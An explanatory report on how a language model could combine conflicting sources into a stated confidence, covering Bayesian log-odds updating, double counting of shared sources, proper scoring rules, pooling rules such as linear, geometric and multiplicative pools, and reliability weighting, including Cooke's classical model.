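# How a language model should combine conflicting sources into stated confidence

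## What goes into a stated confidence, and what does it report?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage one word or part of a word at a time. Its answers to questions often include a degree of certainty, such as "probably", "almost certainly" or "about 80%". On many of those questions, the sources disagree. For example, two trials of a drug may have opposite results, or historians may date the same letter to different decades. A model that answers "probably" has then combined conflicting sources into a single degree of confidence by following some rule, whether or not anyone chose it. Statisticians and philosophers call an explicit rule of this kind a pooling rule, and they compared several of them long before language models existed.

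### Sources, reports and shared origins

Suppose a storm is coming and the people of a small island want to know whether the evening ferry will sail. Of the twenty messages in the island's group chat, fourteen say it will and six say it won't. Each message is a report. The sources are the people with information of their own, in this case those who walked down to the harbour and looked at the waves. There can be fewer sources than reports, because people forward messages. If only four of the fourteen people who said the ferry will sail went to the harbour, and the other ten passed on what those four wrote, then that side has fourteen reports but only four sources. Messages that trace back to the same islander have a shared origin.

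Published research has the same structure. Two papers may analyse one trial, and forty news stories may rest on one press release. Treating such reports as separate pieces of evidence is double counting. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) explains that combining reports as if they were independent overstates the evidence when they share a source of error. Engineers who merge readings from many sensors have long known about this problem.

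### Where a model meets disagreement

A model meets conflicting sources at two points, one of which is training. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes the procedure. The model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) that might come next. A loss function penalises it according to how far those probabilities were from the token that actually followed, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the penalty. What the model retains is its stored knowledge, which *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) calls "parametric knowledge". Each training document makes small changes to parameters that every other document also changes, so a model trained on forty stories that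 rest on one press release has no explicit list showing that they share a source.

Conflicting sources can also reach a model during use, when a user pastes documents into the prompt or a search tool adds them. The model then has the texts together and can, at least in principle, detect that two of them cite the same trial.

Disagreement can therefore sit inside the model's stored knowledge, among the documents in the prompt, or between the prompt and the stored knowledge. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls these intra-memory, inter-context and context-memory conflict. Some of these conflicts are only apparent. Augenstein and colleagues built a set of test questions that separates fixed facts from facts that change over time and facts that depend on viewpoint. Two documents that name different prime ministers may both have been right when written, and a date resolves the conflict. The hard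 cases are those in which the sources contradict each other about the same thing.

### Three percentages that are easy to confuse

A language model computes token probabilities directly, and researchers often read them as confidence. In an example from Keeling and Street, the prompt asserts that Fincher directed *Fight Club* and asks "True or False?" If the model gives the token "True" a probability of 0.75, it is supposedly 75% confident in the claim.

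A token probability is, strictly, a forecast about text. Suppose twenty training documents contain the words "the bridge opened in", followed by 1931 in fourteen of them and 1932 in six. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. If nothing else in the documents tells them apart, the average loss over the twenty is lowest when the model gives 1931 a probability of exactly 0.7. That is the right forecast of how the sentence continues, but it would be the right credence (degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1) about the bridge only by luck, since the fourteen documents may all have copied one guidebook. Real training is far messier, but the example shows that the training objective rewards accurate forecasts of text.

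Stated confidence is how confident the model tells the reader it is, as a number or in words. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, treat numerical statements and behaviour such as hedging as different signals, and warn that neither is interchangeable with token probability. They add that users see only the generated text, so they have to rely on its wording.

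The probability of an answer's tokens can differ widely from the confidence a model states. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) collected answers and stated confidence from five open models on four sets of questions. They then kept both fixed and remeasured the probability of the answer's tokens, changing only the text that came before. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability. Since the evidence for the answers had not changed, a good part of a token probability evidently reflects whether the model would use those words at that point.

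Stated confidence is often higher than token-based confidence. In the models that *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) covers, it was on average 25 to 60 percentage points higher on the same questions. Stated confidence also reflects more than token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Six measures of token probability together explained about 10% of the variation in its stated confidence, whereas activity at the line break just after the answer explained 38%. When the researchers replaced that activity in a high-confidence answer with activity from a low-confidence one, the stated confidence fell. They conclude that the model produces its answer and evaluates it in separate steps.

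It is unclear whether such an evaluation is a credence in the sense that a person has one. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive, and they warn that even if models do have them, the usual methods may not measure them accurately. This report can leave the question open, because we can ask what credence the evidence supports, and whether the model's stated confidence matches it, without knowing what goes on inside the model.

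The remaining percentage is the share of sources that support a view, or of experts who hold it. If 70% of the messages say that the ferry will sail, the chance that it sails could still be higher or lower than 70%. A model that answers "70%" because of that count has reported the share of messages when it was asked for the chance of sailing.

### From a count to a credence

The rule that connects evidence with credence is Bayes' rule. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, put its basic demand simply: evidence confirms a claim if and only if the claim is more probable given the evidence than without it. How much more probable is easiest to work out in odds. The odds of a claim with probability p are p/(1-p), so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Bayes' rule then reads:

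new odds = old odds × (probability of the report if the claim is true) / (probability of the report if the claim is false)

A source has reliability r if it gives the right answer with probability r, whether the claim is true or false. If it affirms the claim, its report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by r/(1-r). Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. On the log-odds scale, log(p/(1-p)), where p is the probability that the claim is true, a report that affirms the claim adds log(r/(1-r)) and a report that denies it subtracts the same amount. A source that is right half the time adds log(1), which is zero, so its report doesn't change the odds.

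Alan Turing used this scale during the Second World War. According to the declassified paper *List of Properties*, he measured such increments in bans, using logarithms to base 10, and in decibans, or tenths of a ban. The scale also makes differences near 0% and 100% easier to see than percentages do. Arbital's online tutorial *Bayes' rule* points out that moving from 99% to 99.9% takes about as much evidence as moving from 50% to 91%.

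For example, a credence of 50% has log-odds of 0. A report of reliability 0.8 in favour of the claim adds ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, which raises the credence to 80%. A second report in favour, from an independent source of the same reliability, raises the log-odds to 2.77 and the credence to 94%. Together the two sources support more than the 80% that each suggests alone, because each has evidence that the other lacks. If a third such source denies the claim, the credence returns to 80%.

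In the ferry example, the starting point is again 50%, and everyone who went to the harbour has a reliability of 0.6, since waves are hard to judge. Each independent report then has a weight of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.405.

Fourteen of the twenty messages are hopeful, eight more than the other six. If all twenty come from people who looked for themselves, the log-odds that the ferry will sail are 8 × 0.405 = 3.24, and the right credence is 96%.

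If the fourteen hopeful messages come from four people and the six gloomy ones from six different people, the balance is four against six. The log-odds are -2 × 0.405 = -0.81, and the right credence is 31%.

The chat looks the same in both cases, with 70% of messages in favour, but neither answer is close to 70%. The answer also depends on the starting probability. If the ferry sails on only one stormy evening in ten, the twenty independent messages support a credence of 74% instead of 96%.

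The example simplifies by assuming that each source's reliability is known and that a forwarded message adds no evidence. Often neither is true. Someone who forwards a message may have looked out of the window first, and *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* notes that when several noisy reports come from one source, counting only one of them discards some evidence. A repeated report is usually worth more than nothing but less than an independent one.

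### Scoring a stated confidence

On any one evening the ferry either sails or doesn't, and neither outcome shows that 31% was wrong, so stated probabilities have to be checked against many cases. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense define a model as calibrated if a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. For example, four in five of the claims to which it gives 80% should turn out true. The idea comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 forecasts of rain and found that when the forecaster gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained only about half the time.

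Brier also proposed what is now called the Brier score. In its common modern form, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. (Brier's own version adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles these values.) He wanted a score that forecasters could not game. He wrote that a forecaster who tries to beat it by stating only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, is "fooling nobody but himself".

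The reason is short enough to give in full. Let q be someone's actual credence and p the probability that she states. By her own lights, the penalty she should expect is

q(1-p)² + (1-q)p² = (p-q)² + q(1-q).

The last term does not depend on what she states, and (p-q)² is zero when she states her actual credence and positive otherwise. Her expected score is therefore best only when she states what she believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

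Not every sensible-looking score passes the test. Suppose the penalty were the plain difference between the stated probability and the outcome, without the square. The expected penalties for someone whose credence is 70% would be these:

| Stated probability | Expected squared difference (Brier score) | Expected plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
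| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A forecaster scored by the plain difference between her stated confidence and the outcome does best to claim certainty. Many tests of language models have a related flaw. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a blind guess never scores worse than admitting ignorance.

A proper score can also distinguish between models that are equally well calibrated. Suppose a model answers the ferry question on many islands, always with fourteen messages against six, and always says 70%. On 60% of the islands the twenty messages are independent, and the ferry sails 96% of the time. On the other 40%, the fourteen messages come from only four people, and the ferry sails 31% of the time. The ferry therefore sails 70% of the time overall, so the model is perfectly calibrated even though it only counts messages.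 But its forecasts lack sharpness, which is Gneiting and Raftery's term for how concentrated a forecaster's probabilities are. They hold that good forecasts should be as sharp as calibration allows. The model's average Brier score is 0.21. A model that checked where the messages came from, and said 96% or 31% accordingly, would be just as well calibrated and would score 0.107.

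## How do the standard pooling rules treat disagreement?

Each islander in the ferry example answered yes or no, but many sources give probabilities. If one forecaster puts the chance of a flood at 90% and another puts it at 20%, a reader who wants a single figure needs a pooling rule to combine them. Three rules are the most common in the literature, and they can give quite different results for the same two forecasts.

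### Averaging and adding up

Suppose that n sources give a claim the probabilities p₁, ..., pₙ, and that their weights w₁, ..., wₙ are never negative and sum to 1. The linear pool is the weighted average of the probabilities:

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + ... + wₙpₙ

Dietrich and List's *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014) traces linear pooling to a 1961 paper by Stone, or even to Laplace. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) calls it "typically the method of choice" in practice.

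The geometric pool averages log-odds instead. With L(p) for log(p/(1-p)), the rule for a yes/no claim is:

L(pooled probability) = w₁L(p₁) + ... + wₙL(pₙ)

Its name comes from the version for questions with several possible answers. That version raises each source's probability for an answer to the power of that source's weight, multiplies the results for each answer, and rescales the products so that they sum to 1 across all the answers.

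The multiplicative pool needs a prior, which is the probability that all the sources would have given before they collected any evidence of their own. It treats each source's departure from the prior as separate evidence and adds the departures up:

L(pooled probability) = L(prior) + [L(p₁) - L(prior)] + ... + [L(pₙ) - L(prior)]

This is Bayes' rule for sources whose evidence does not overlap, so it is also called the Bayesian pool. When the prior is 0.5, L(prior) is zero, so the pooled log-odds are the sum of the sources' log-odds.

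Two cases, with equal weights and a prior of 0.5, show how far the rules can diverge:

| Sources | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

In odds, 0.9 is 9 to 1 and 0.2 is 1 to 4. The multiplicative pool multiplies 9 by 1/4 to get odds of 2.25, a probability of 0.69. The geometric pool takes the square root of 2.25 to get odds of 1.5, a probability of 0.60. Both probabilities are above the plain average because 0.9 is further from even odds than 0.2.

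Extreme opinions have much more influence on the geometric and multiplicative pools, which combine log-odds, than on the linear pool, which averages probabilities. If the sources give 0.9 and 0.001, the linear pool is 0.45, the geometric pool 0.09 and the multiplicative pool 0.01. If one source gives exactly 0, the geometric and multiplicative pools are also 0, unless another source gives exactly 1, which makes the formula undefined. Dietrich and List therefore define these two rules only for sources that give every possibility a probability above zero.

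The ferry calculation that gave 96% was in effect a multiplicative pool of fourteen sources at 60% and six at 40%. Either kind of averaging would have given 54%.

### Does agreement add anything?

The linear and geometric pools preserve unanimity, meaning that if all the sources give the same probabilities, so does the pool. This is because the arithmetic and geometric averages of 0.7 and 0.7 are both 0.7. The multiplicative pool does not preserve unanimity. It can combine two sources that are each 70% sure into a probability of 84%, which at first looks like a fault because neither source is that confident.

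In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) argue that a pooled credence can often be higher or lower than that of any single source, an effect they call synergy. They borrow an example from philosopher David Christensen. A doctor is 97% confident of the right dose for a patient, after allowing for a possible calculation error. An equally qualified colleague independently calculates the same dose with 96% confidence. A linear pool with equal weights gives 96.5%, so under this rule the first doctor should become less sure after hearing that a colleague agrees. The multiplicative pool gives 99.9%.

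Suppose a spectator is 80% sure that horse A won a race, and a friend who also watched reports 80% too. If the friend is more likely to report 80% when A has won than when A has lost, then by Bayes' rule the report must raise the spectator's credence, whatever that credence was before. How far it should rise depends on how much likelier the report is if A won. The multiplicative pool with a prior of 0.5, called Upco, gives exactly the right credence if a report of 80% is four times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, a report of 90% is nine times as likely, and so on.

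Counterintuitively, ten independent jurors who are each right 80% of the time and all vote the same way provide as much support for their verdict as 1,010 such jurors voting against 1,000. Only the margin matters, as with the ferry messages, and here it is ten in both cases. Averaging the jurors' opinions would instead give 80% in the unanimous case and barely above 50% in the split one.

The multiplicative answer also depends heavily on the prior. Easwaran and colleagues describe friends in Southern California who are planning a day at the beach and know that four days in five there are sunny. If three of them each give Saturday an 80% chance of sunshine, they have reported only the climate, and the pool should stay at 80%. With a prior of 0.5 it would rise to 98%. For two sources at 0.7, the right pooled value could be almost anything:

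| Prior shared by the two sources | Multiplicative pool of 0.7 and 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 |

In the last row, each source's 70% reflects evidence against something that had looked very likely, and the combined evidence makes it improbable. A reader who sees only "70%" twice can't tell these rows apart.

Synergy can also push the pooled probability too high. Two people draw a coin from an urn that holds fair coins and coins that land heads two times in three. Each has separate evidence about which kind they drew, and each gives heads a probability of 60%. Multiplying the odds of heads gives 69%, but no coin in the urn lands heads that often. Easwaran and colleagues fix this by pooling the opinions about which kind of coin it is, rather than the opinions about heads. Each person must be 60% sure that the coin is biased. Multiplying those odds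 gives 69%, which makes the probability of heads 62%.

The same idea works for a coin of unknown bias. Suppose two people start out considering every possible bias equally likely, and one sees three heads in four tosses while the other sees five heads in six. If they multiply their probabilities for each possible bias and rescale, they get the opinion of someone who saw all ten tosses. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains this as a general feature of Upco, which in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own when the opinions are about objective chances, even if nobody has described that evidence.

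### Pooling one claim at a time

Under a rule with event-wise independence, the pooled probability of a claim depends only on the probabilities that the sources give to that claim. All three pools have this property for a single yes/no question with fixed weights and a fixed prior, but only some of them have it when a question has three or more possible answers.

Suppose two historians want to date a letter to the 1810s, 1820s or 1830s. The probabilities below adapt an example from Easwaran and colleagues, and the multiplicative pool starts from equal priors:

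| First historian (1810s, 1820s, 1830s) | Second historian | Linear pool for 1820s | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 33% | 37% | 40% |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 33% | 33% | 29% |

Both historians give the 1820s one chance in three in both rows, so the linear pool does the same. The other rules also depend on the probabilities the historians give the remaining decades. In the top row, each historian has evidence against a decade that the other favours, but neither has much against the 1820s, so the 1820s become more probable under these rules. In the bottom row, both lean towards the 1810s, and combining their evidence under the multiplicative pool lowers the probability of the 1820s.

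Dietrich and List give two practical arguments for event-wise independence. It lets a committee settle its questions one by one, and it stops anyone from shifting the pooled probability of snow by adding hail to the list of questions. Neither argument concerns accuracy. In the letter case, I see no reason to ignore half of what the historians said if they have independent evidence. Easwaran and colleagues reject event-wise independence based on a similar case with three horses.

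### New evidence, before or after pooling

Suppose the two flood forecasters, at 0.9 and 0.2, learn the result of a new test. This result occurs 80% of the time if a flood is coming and 20% of the time if not, so it multiplies anyone's odds of a flood by four. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if it gives the same answer whether we update each source's probability on such shared evidence before pooling or update the pooled probability afterwards.

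| Order of events | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, then update the pool on the result | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Both sources update, then pool | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Only the first source updates, then pool | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The geometric pool gives 0.86 in both of the top rows, so it passes. The multiplicative pool fails because it counts the result twice when both sources have used it. However, only the multiplicative pool gives the same answer in the first row as in the last, where a single source holds the evidence privately. Dietrich and List call this property individualwise Bayesianity and prove that only multiplicative pools have it.

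The linear pool fails both comparisons because its weights stay fixed. The first forecaster gave the test result a probability of 74%, and the second gave it only 32%. If the equal weights mean that each forecaster is equally likely to be right, they should shift to about 0.70 and 0.30 after the result. With those weights, the average of the updated forecasts is 0.83 again.

Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, explain why the order should not matter by extending Dutch-book arguments to groups. These arguments show that someone who updates incorrectly can be led into bets that lose money whatever happens. Dietrich and List add that if the order matters, a person who holds a relevant fact can steer the result by choosing when to disclose it.

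When sources arrive one at a time, the result of averaging can also depend on their order. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, someone with a credence of 0.3 meets a peer at 0.5 and then another at 0.8. If she averages her current credence with each peer's in turn, she ends at 0.6. If she meets them in the opposite order, she ends at 0.525, and if she averages all three credences at once, she gets 0.533. She can avoid this by keeping count of everyone she has already included. The multiplicative pool gives 0.63 in any order.

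### Why no rule has every attractive property

Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that, for questions with more than two possible answers, only linear pools both preserve unanimity and have event-wise independence. But a linear pool is externally Bayesian only if it gives one source all the weight, which the literature calls a dictatorship, so no rule that draws on more than one source has all three properties.

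If we give up event-wise independence, we can use the geometric pool. Genest shows in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that it is the only externally Bayesian rule under certain regularity conditions. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986) describe all externally Bayesian rules in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*.

Preserving unanimity also conflicts with treating private evidence correctly. Suppose two sources start with a credence of 0.5, and each privately receives an independent report of reliability 0.8. Both sources then have a credence of 0.8, so a rule that preserves unanimity must return 0.8. But as we saw, the two reports together raise a credence of 0.5 to 0.94, so a pool that reflects all the evidence must return 0.94.

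Averaging can also fail to preserve agreement that two questions are unrelated. Suppose one person gives each of two coins a 1/3 chance of heads, another gives each a 2/3 chance, and both think the tosses are independent. In the average of their opinions, heads on the first coin raises the chance of heads on the second from 1/2 to 5/9. Dietrich and List doubt that a rule should preserve every such agreement, since some are accidental, but they think it reasonable to preserve those that reflect causal structure.

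Sources may also misreport on purpose. If one source believes a claim with probability 0.7 and another reports 0.3, their average is 0.5, but the first source can raise it to 0.65 by reporting 1. Dietrich and List (2023) show that, except in trivial cases, every rule that preserves consensus and isn't a dictatorship can be manipulated this way.

### Which rule fits which information

These results still leave grounds for choosing a rule, because the properties suit different purposes. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews work on both forming a consensus and using experts, and the two aims can call for different rules. A committee that needs a joint position may care most that every member has a fair say. Someone who consults experts wants the answer that the experts' evidence supports, and a language model answering a factual question is in the same position.

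Dietrich and List match the rules to different situations. They think the linear pool can be justified on grounds of fairness but not accuracy. The geometric pool suits sources who have the same information but interpret it differently, such as doctors who have all read the same scan. The multiplicative pool suits sources who each have private information beyond a shared background, such as doctors who have each run a different test.

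Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, show that Bayes' rule can lead to a linear pool when the person consulting the experts has specified only what opinions she expects from them on average and imposes a consistency condition on the result. So a linear pool can be reasonable when one knows very little about one's sources.

Shared information doesn't always rule out synergy either. When two friends split a restaurant bill, they have the same evidence, yet if both work out $43 each, the answer is more likely to be right than if only one had done the sum, because their arithmetic errors are independent. Easwaran and colleagues find a smaller effect when two meteorologists read the same data and both put the chance of rain at 55%. If the data support either 60% or 40%, and each meteorologist reads them as supporting 60% but is only 75% sure of having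 read them correctly, their agreement justifies 58%.

In most real collections of sources, some information is shared and some is private, and Dietrich and List say that neither rule is then right as it stands. For two sources at 0.7 with a prior of 0.5, the right combined confidence lies between 0.70 and 0.84, depending on how much their evidence and errors overlap.

### Extremising an average

Forecasting researchers often deal with the middle ground by averaging first and then pushing the result away from 50%. The usual method multiplies the average log-odds by a factor a greater than 1:

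L(pooled probability) = a × average of L(p₁), ..., L(pₙ)

An average of 70% becomes 78% with a = 1.5 and 84% with a = 2. For n sources and a prior of 0.5, a = 1 gives the geometric pool and a = n gives the multiplicative pool, so the factor represents how much separate information the sources are assumed to have.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why averaged forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. One reason is that the probability scale is bounded. A forecaster whose considered view is 95% can err upwards by at most five points but downwards by many more, so random errors pull the average towards the middle. The other is that sensible forecasters hedge to allow for what they don't know. When each has a different piece of the evidence, the group knows more than any member, but an average keeps all of the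 individual hedging.

In *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, Satopää and colleagues (2014) tested the method on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people and found it more accurate than several common alternatives, including the plain average. That is good evidence for using it with crowds of this kind, whose members read different things. But if fifty forecasters all say 70% because they have seen the same poll, extremising to 84% raises the stated confidence with no extra evidence to support it.

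The formula also treats 50% as the neutral point. Suppose an event happens one time in ten, and two forecasters with independent evidence both raise their estimate to 30%. The multiplicative pool with the correct prior gives 62%. Extremising with a = 1.5 gives 22%, because it pushes any forecast below 50% towards zero, even though both forecasters found evidence for the event.

### Treating opinions as data

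In the 1970s the decision theorist Peter Morris proposed a more general approach, which treats a source's probability as an observation, like an instrument reading. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* describes how a decision maker uses Bayes' rule to combine the experts' opinions with her own prior. The effect of an expert's opinion then depends on how often the expert would give it if the claim were true, and how often if it were false.

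Suppose a forecaster has said "70%" before 30% of rainy days and 5% of dry ones. Her "70%" is six times as likely before a rainy day as before a dry one, so it multiplies the odds of rain by six. That raises a prior of 50% to 86%, and a prior of 10% to 40%. The calculation uses her "70%" only to look up how often she has said it before each kind of weather. This lets the method correct for overcautious forecasters, and for pundits who are wrong so reliably that their confidence counts against a claim.

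With several sources, the reader needs the probability of every combination of opinions, given each possible answer. If the sources are independent once the answer is fixed, this is the product of the probabilities of each source's opinion, and Genest and Schervish derive a product formula for that case. If the sources tend to make the same mistakes, the joint probabilities reflect this, and the pooled probability moves less than it would if the sources were independent.

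Easwaran and colleagues accept this as the correct standard but think it is too demanding for people. For a question with four possible answers and two peers who round their probabilities to the nearest tenth, they count more than 300,000 combinations that need a probability. Someone who has just met a professor from a distant university also has no record of her past opinions to draw on. Dietrich and List add that a group would have to agree on all these probabilities. A single reader, human or machine, doesn't need that agreement but still has to find the probabilities. The simpler pools are best seen as shortcuts that give the right answer under particular assumptions about these probabilities.

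### Agreement for incompatible reasons

All the rules so far give a source the same weight on every question. In *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, Hill (2026) uses a central bank example to show how this can go wrong. Two economists are considering a rise in interest rates, which is acceptable only if it does little harm to both the labour market and the property market. Laura is an expert on labour and Ray on property.

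| Probability of little harm to | Laura's view | Ray's view |
|---|---|---|
| the labour market | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| the property market | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| both markets | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Laura and Ray both give 0.09 in the last row, so a linear pool returns 0.09 there whatever their weights. But Laura's figure is low because of her view on property, which Ray knows more about, and Ray's is low because of his view on labour, which Laura knows more about. Philosophers and economists call this spurious unanimity. If each deferred to the other's expertise, they would give each market a 90% chance of escaping serious harm. Both treat the markets as independent, so the chance that both markets escape would be 81%.

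The geometric pool with equal weights does somewhat better. It gives each market 50% and the two together 25%, but it still can't give more weight to Laura on labour and to Ray on property.

Hill's solution is to pool how confident the sources are in their judgements along with the judgements themselves. Each source has an implausibility score for every candidate set of probabilities. The score rises as the candidate moves away from what the source believes, and it rises faster on questions where the source has more expertise. The rule averages the sources' scores, and the pooled opinion is the candidate with the lowest average. In symbols, it is the p that minimises

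Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ d(pⱼ, pᵢⱼ)

where pᵢⱼ is what source i believes about question j, wᵢⱼ is the weight of that source on that question, and d measures the distance between two opinions. Suppose Laura has three times Ray's weight on labour, Ray has three times hers on property, and their views on the combined question count for almost nothing. With squared distances, each market then gets 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Each has a 30% chance of serious harm, so the chance that at least one suffers is at most 60%, and the chance that both escape is at least 40%. The pool settles on 40%, the permitted value closest to the 9% on which the two economists agreed.

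That is a large improvement on 9%, though it is still visibly pulled towards the spurious figure. If the markets are independent, as both economists think, 70% for each implies 49% for both. Hill also describes a version that pools opinions about how the two markets are related rather than opinions about the combined outcome.

The older rules are special cases in which distances depend only on the overall probabilities, regardless of topic. Squared distance then gives the linear pool, and relative entropy gives the geometric pool. Hill also proves that pooling and updating confidence give the same result in either order, provided that the sources revise their confidence by a matching rule. The method requires a separate weight for every source on every question.

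## When should some sources count for more than others?

Most pooling rules need a weight for each source. For yes/no questions and independent sources, a short formula turns each source's reliability into the best possible weight. But readers rarely know how reliable each source is, and much of the literature is about how to estimate this or what to do when that isn't possible.

### The best weights for known reliabilities

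As we saw with the ferry, when sources err independently, each one moves the log-odds of a claim up or down by an amount that depends only on its reliability. For source i with reliability pᵢ, that amount is

wᵢ = log(pᵢ/(1-pᵢ))

These amounts are also the best voting weights. If the claim starts at 50%, it is more likely true than false exactly when the amounts add up to more than zero, so no other way of using the same votes can be right more often. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982).

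| Reliability | Weight (natural log) | Equivalent number of sources at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 5.4 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 11.3 |

One source at 0.9 therefore outweighs five at 0.6 but not six. If the 0.9 source affirms a claim that five 0.6 sources deny, the right credence is 54%. A sixth denial lowers it to 44%.

Weak sources can still be useful alongside strong ones. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider a group with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Following one of the best members gives the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 87.7% for a simple majority vote. Weighting each vote by the log-odds of the member's reliability raises accuracy to 92.7%, because the two strong members decide the answer when they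 agree, and a majority of the other three breaks the tie when they disagree.

In another of their examples, three members have reliabilities of 0.55, 0.6 and 0.7, and the third outweighs the other two combined. The best decision rule therefore follows the third member alone, but a stated confidence should still take the other two into account. The credence in the third member's answer is 56% if they both disagree with it and 81% if they both agree.

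The difference between decisions and confidence also matters for large groups. In the simulations in *One person, one weight*, optimal weighting almost always picks the same option as a simple majority. But three unanimous sources justify a credence of 77% if each has a reliability of 0.6, and 99.9% if each has 0.9. A model that has to state a probability therefore needs the reliabilities even when it is obvious which option the sources favor.

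Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the weight log((K-1)p/(1-p)) for a source that is right with probability p on questions with K possible answers, assuming that its errors fall evenly on the wrong answers. A source that is right 40% of the time gets a positive weight on a four-way question, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, but a negative weight on a yes/no question, so its vote there counts against the answer it gives.

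### Estimating reliability from a track record

Estimating p by simple counting gives infinite weight to any source with a perfect record. If a source has been right k times out of m, the estimate is k/m and the weight is log(k/(m-k)). No number of other sources can then outweigh one that has been right three times out of three.

Berend and Kontorovich avoid this by starting from a prior for the source's reliability. If the prior treats every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the best weight for a source with k right answers out of m is log((k+1)/(m-k+1)). A source that got three out of three right gets the same weight as one known to be 80% reliable, and a source that got thirty out of thirty right gets the same weight as one known to be 97% reliable. A source with no record gets a weight of zero.

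They also simulated panels of five experts to see how much data the simple count needs to outperform a cautious rule, which keeps weights small by setting each to k/m - 1/2. In one simulation, the simple count overtook the cautious rule after about 13 past answers per expert. In another, with reliabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the simple count needed about 60. Few sources a reader meets have 60 past answers that someone has checked.

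### Cooke's classical model

Engineers and risk analysts often need expert estimates of quantities that nobody has measured, such as how far an ice sheet will raise the sea level. The experts have no track record on such estimates, so Roger Cooke's classical model creates one for each expert on the spot. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) describes the procedure.

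Each expert answers the questions of interest along with seed questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the seed questions, but the analysts do or soon will. For every quantity, an expert gives three values, which the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values create four intervals, which should contain the truth with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

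The calibration score compares these probabilities with what happened. Let sⱼ be the share of the N seed answers that fell in interval j, and pⱼ the share that should have. The analyst computes

2N × Σⱼ sⱼ ln(sⱼ/pⱼ)

and then asks how likely a value at least this large would be if the expert's probabilities were right. This likelihood, a p-value from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, is the score.

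Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten seed questions. Five true values fall in each of Ana's two middle intervals, so she scores about 0.55. Ben's ranges are too narrow. Three true values fall below his 5% values, three fall above his 95% values, and two fall in each middle interval, so he scores about 0.002.

The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with a background distribution, usually a flat one that covers all the experts' answers. The score for one question is ∫ f ln(f/g), where f is the expert's density and g is the background density, and the analyst averages it over the questions. The score does not depend on the true answers, so an expert can raise it just by giving narrower ranges. But ranges a tenth as wide add only about 2 to the score, whereas overconfidence can divide the calibration score by hundreds.

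An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off. In the long run, the cut-off gives experts an incentive to state what they believe. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the pooled forecast its best score on the seed questions, then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and uses them in a linear pool. If Ana's information score is 0.5 and Ben's is 1.5, Ana gets 99% of the weight even without a cut-off. A variant computes the information score separately for each question, so experts can lower their own weight on questions they know little about by giving wide ranges.

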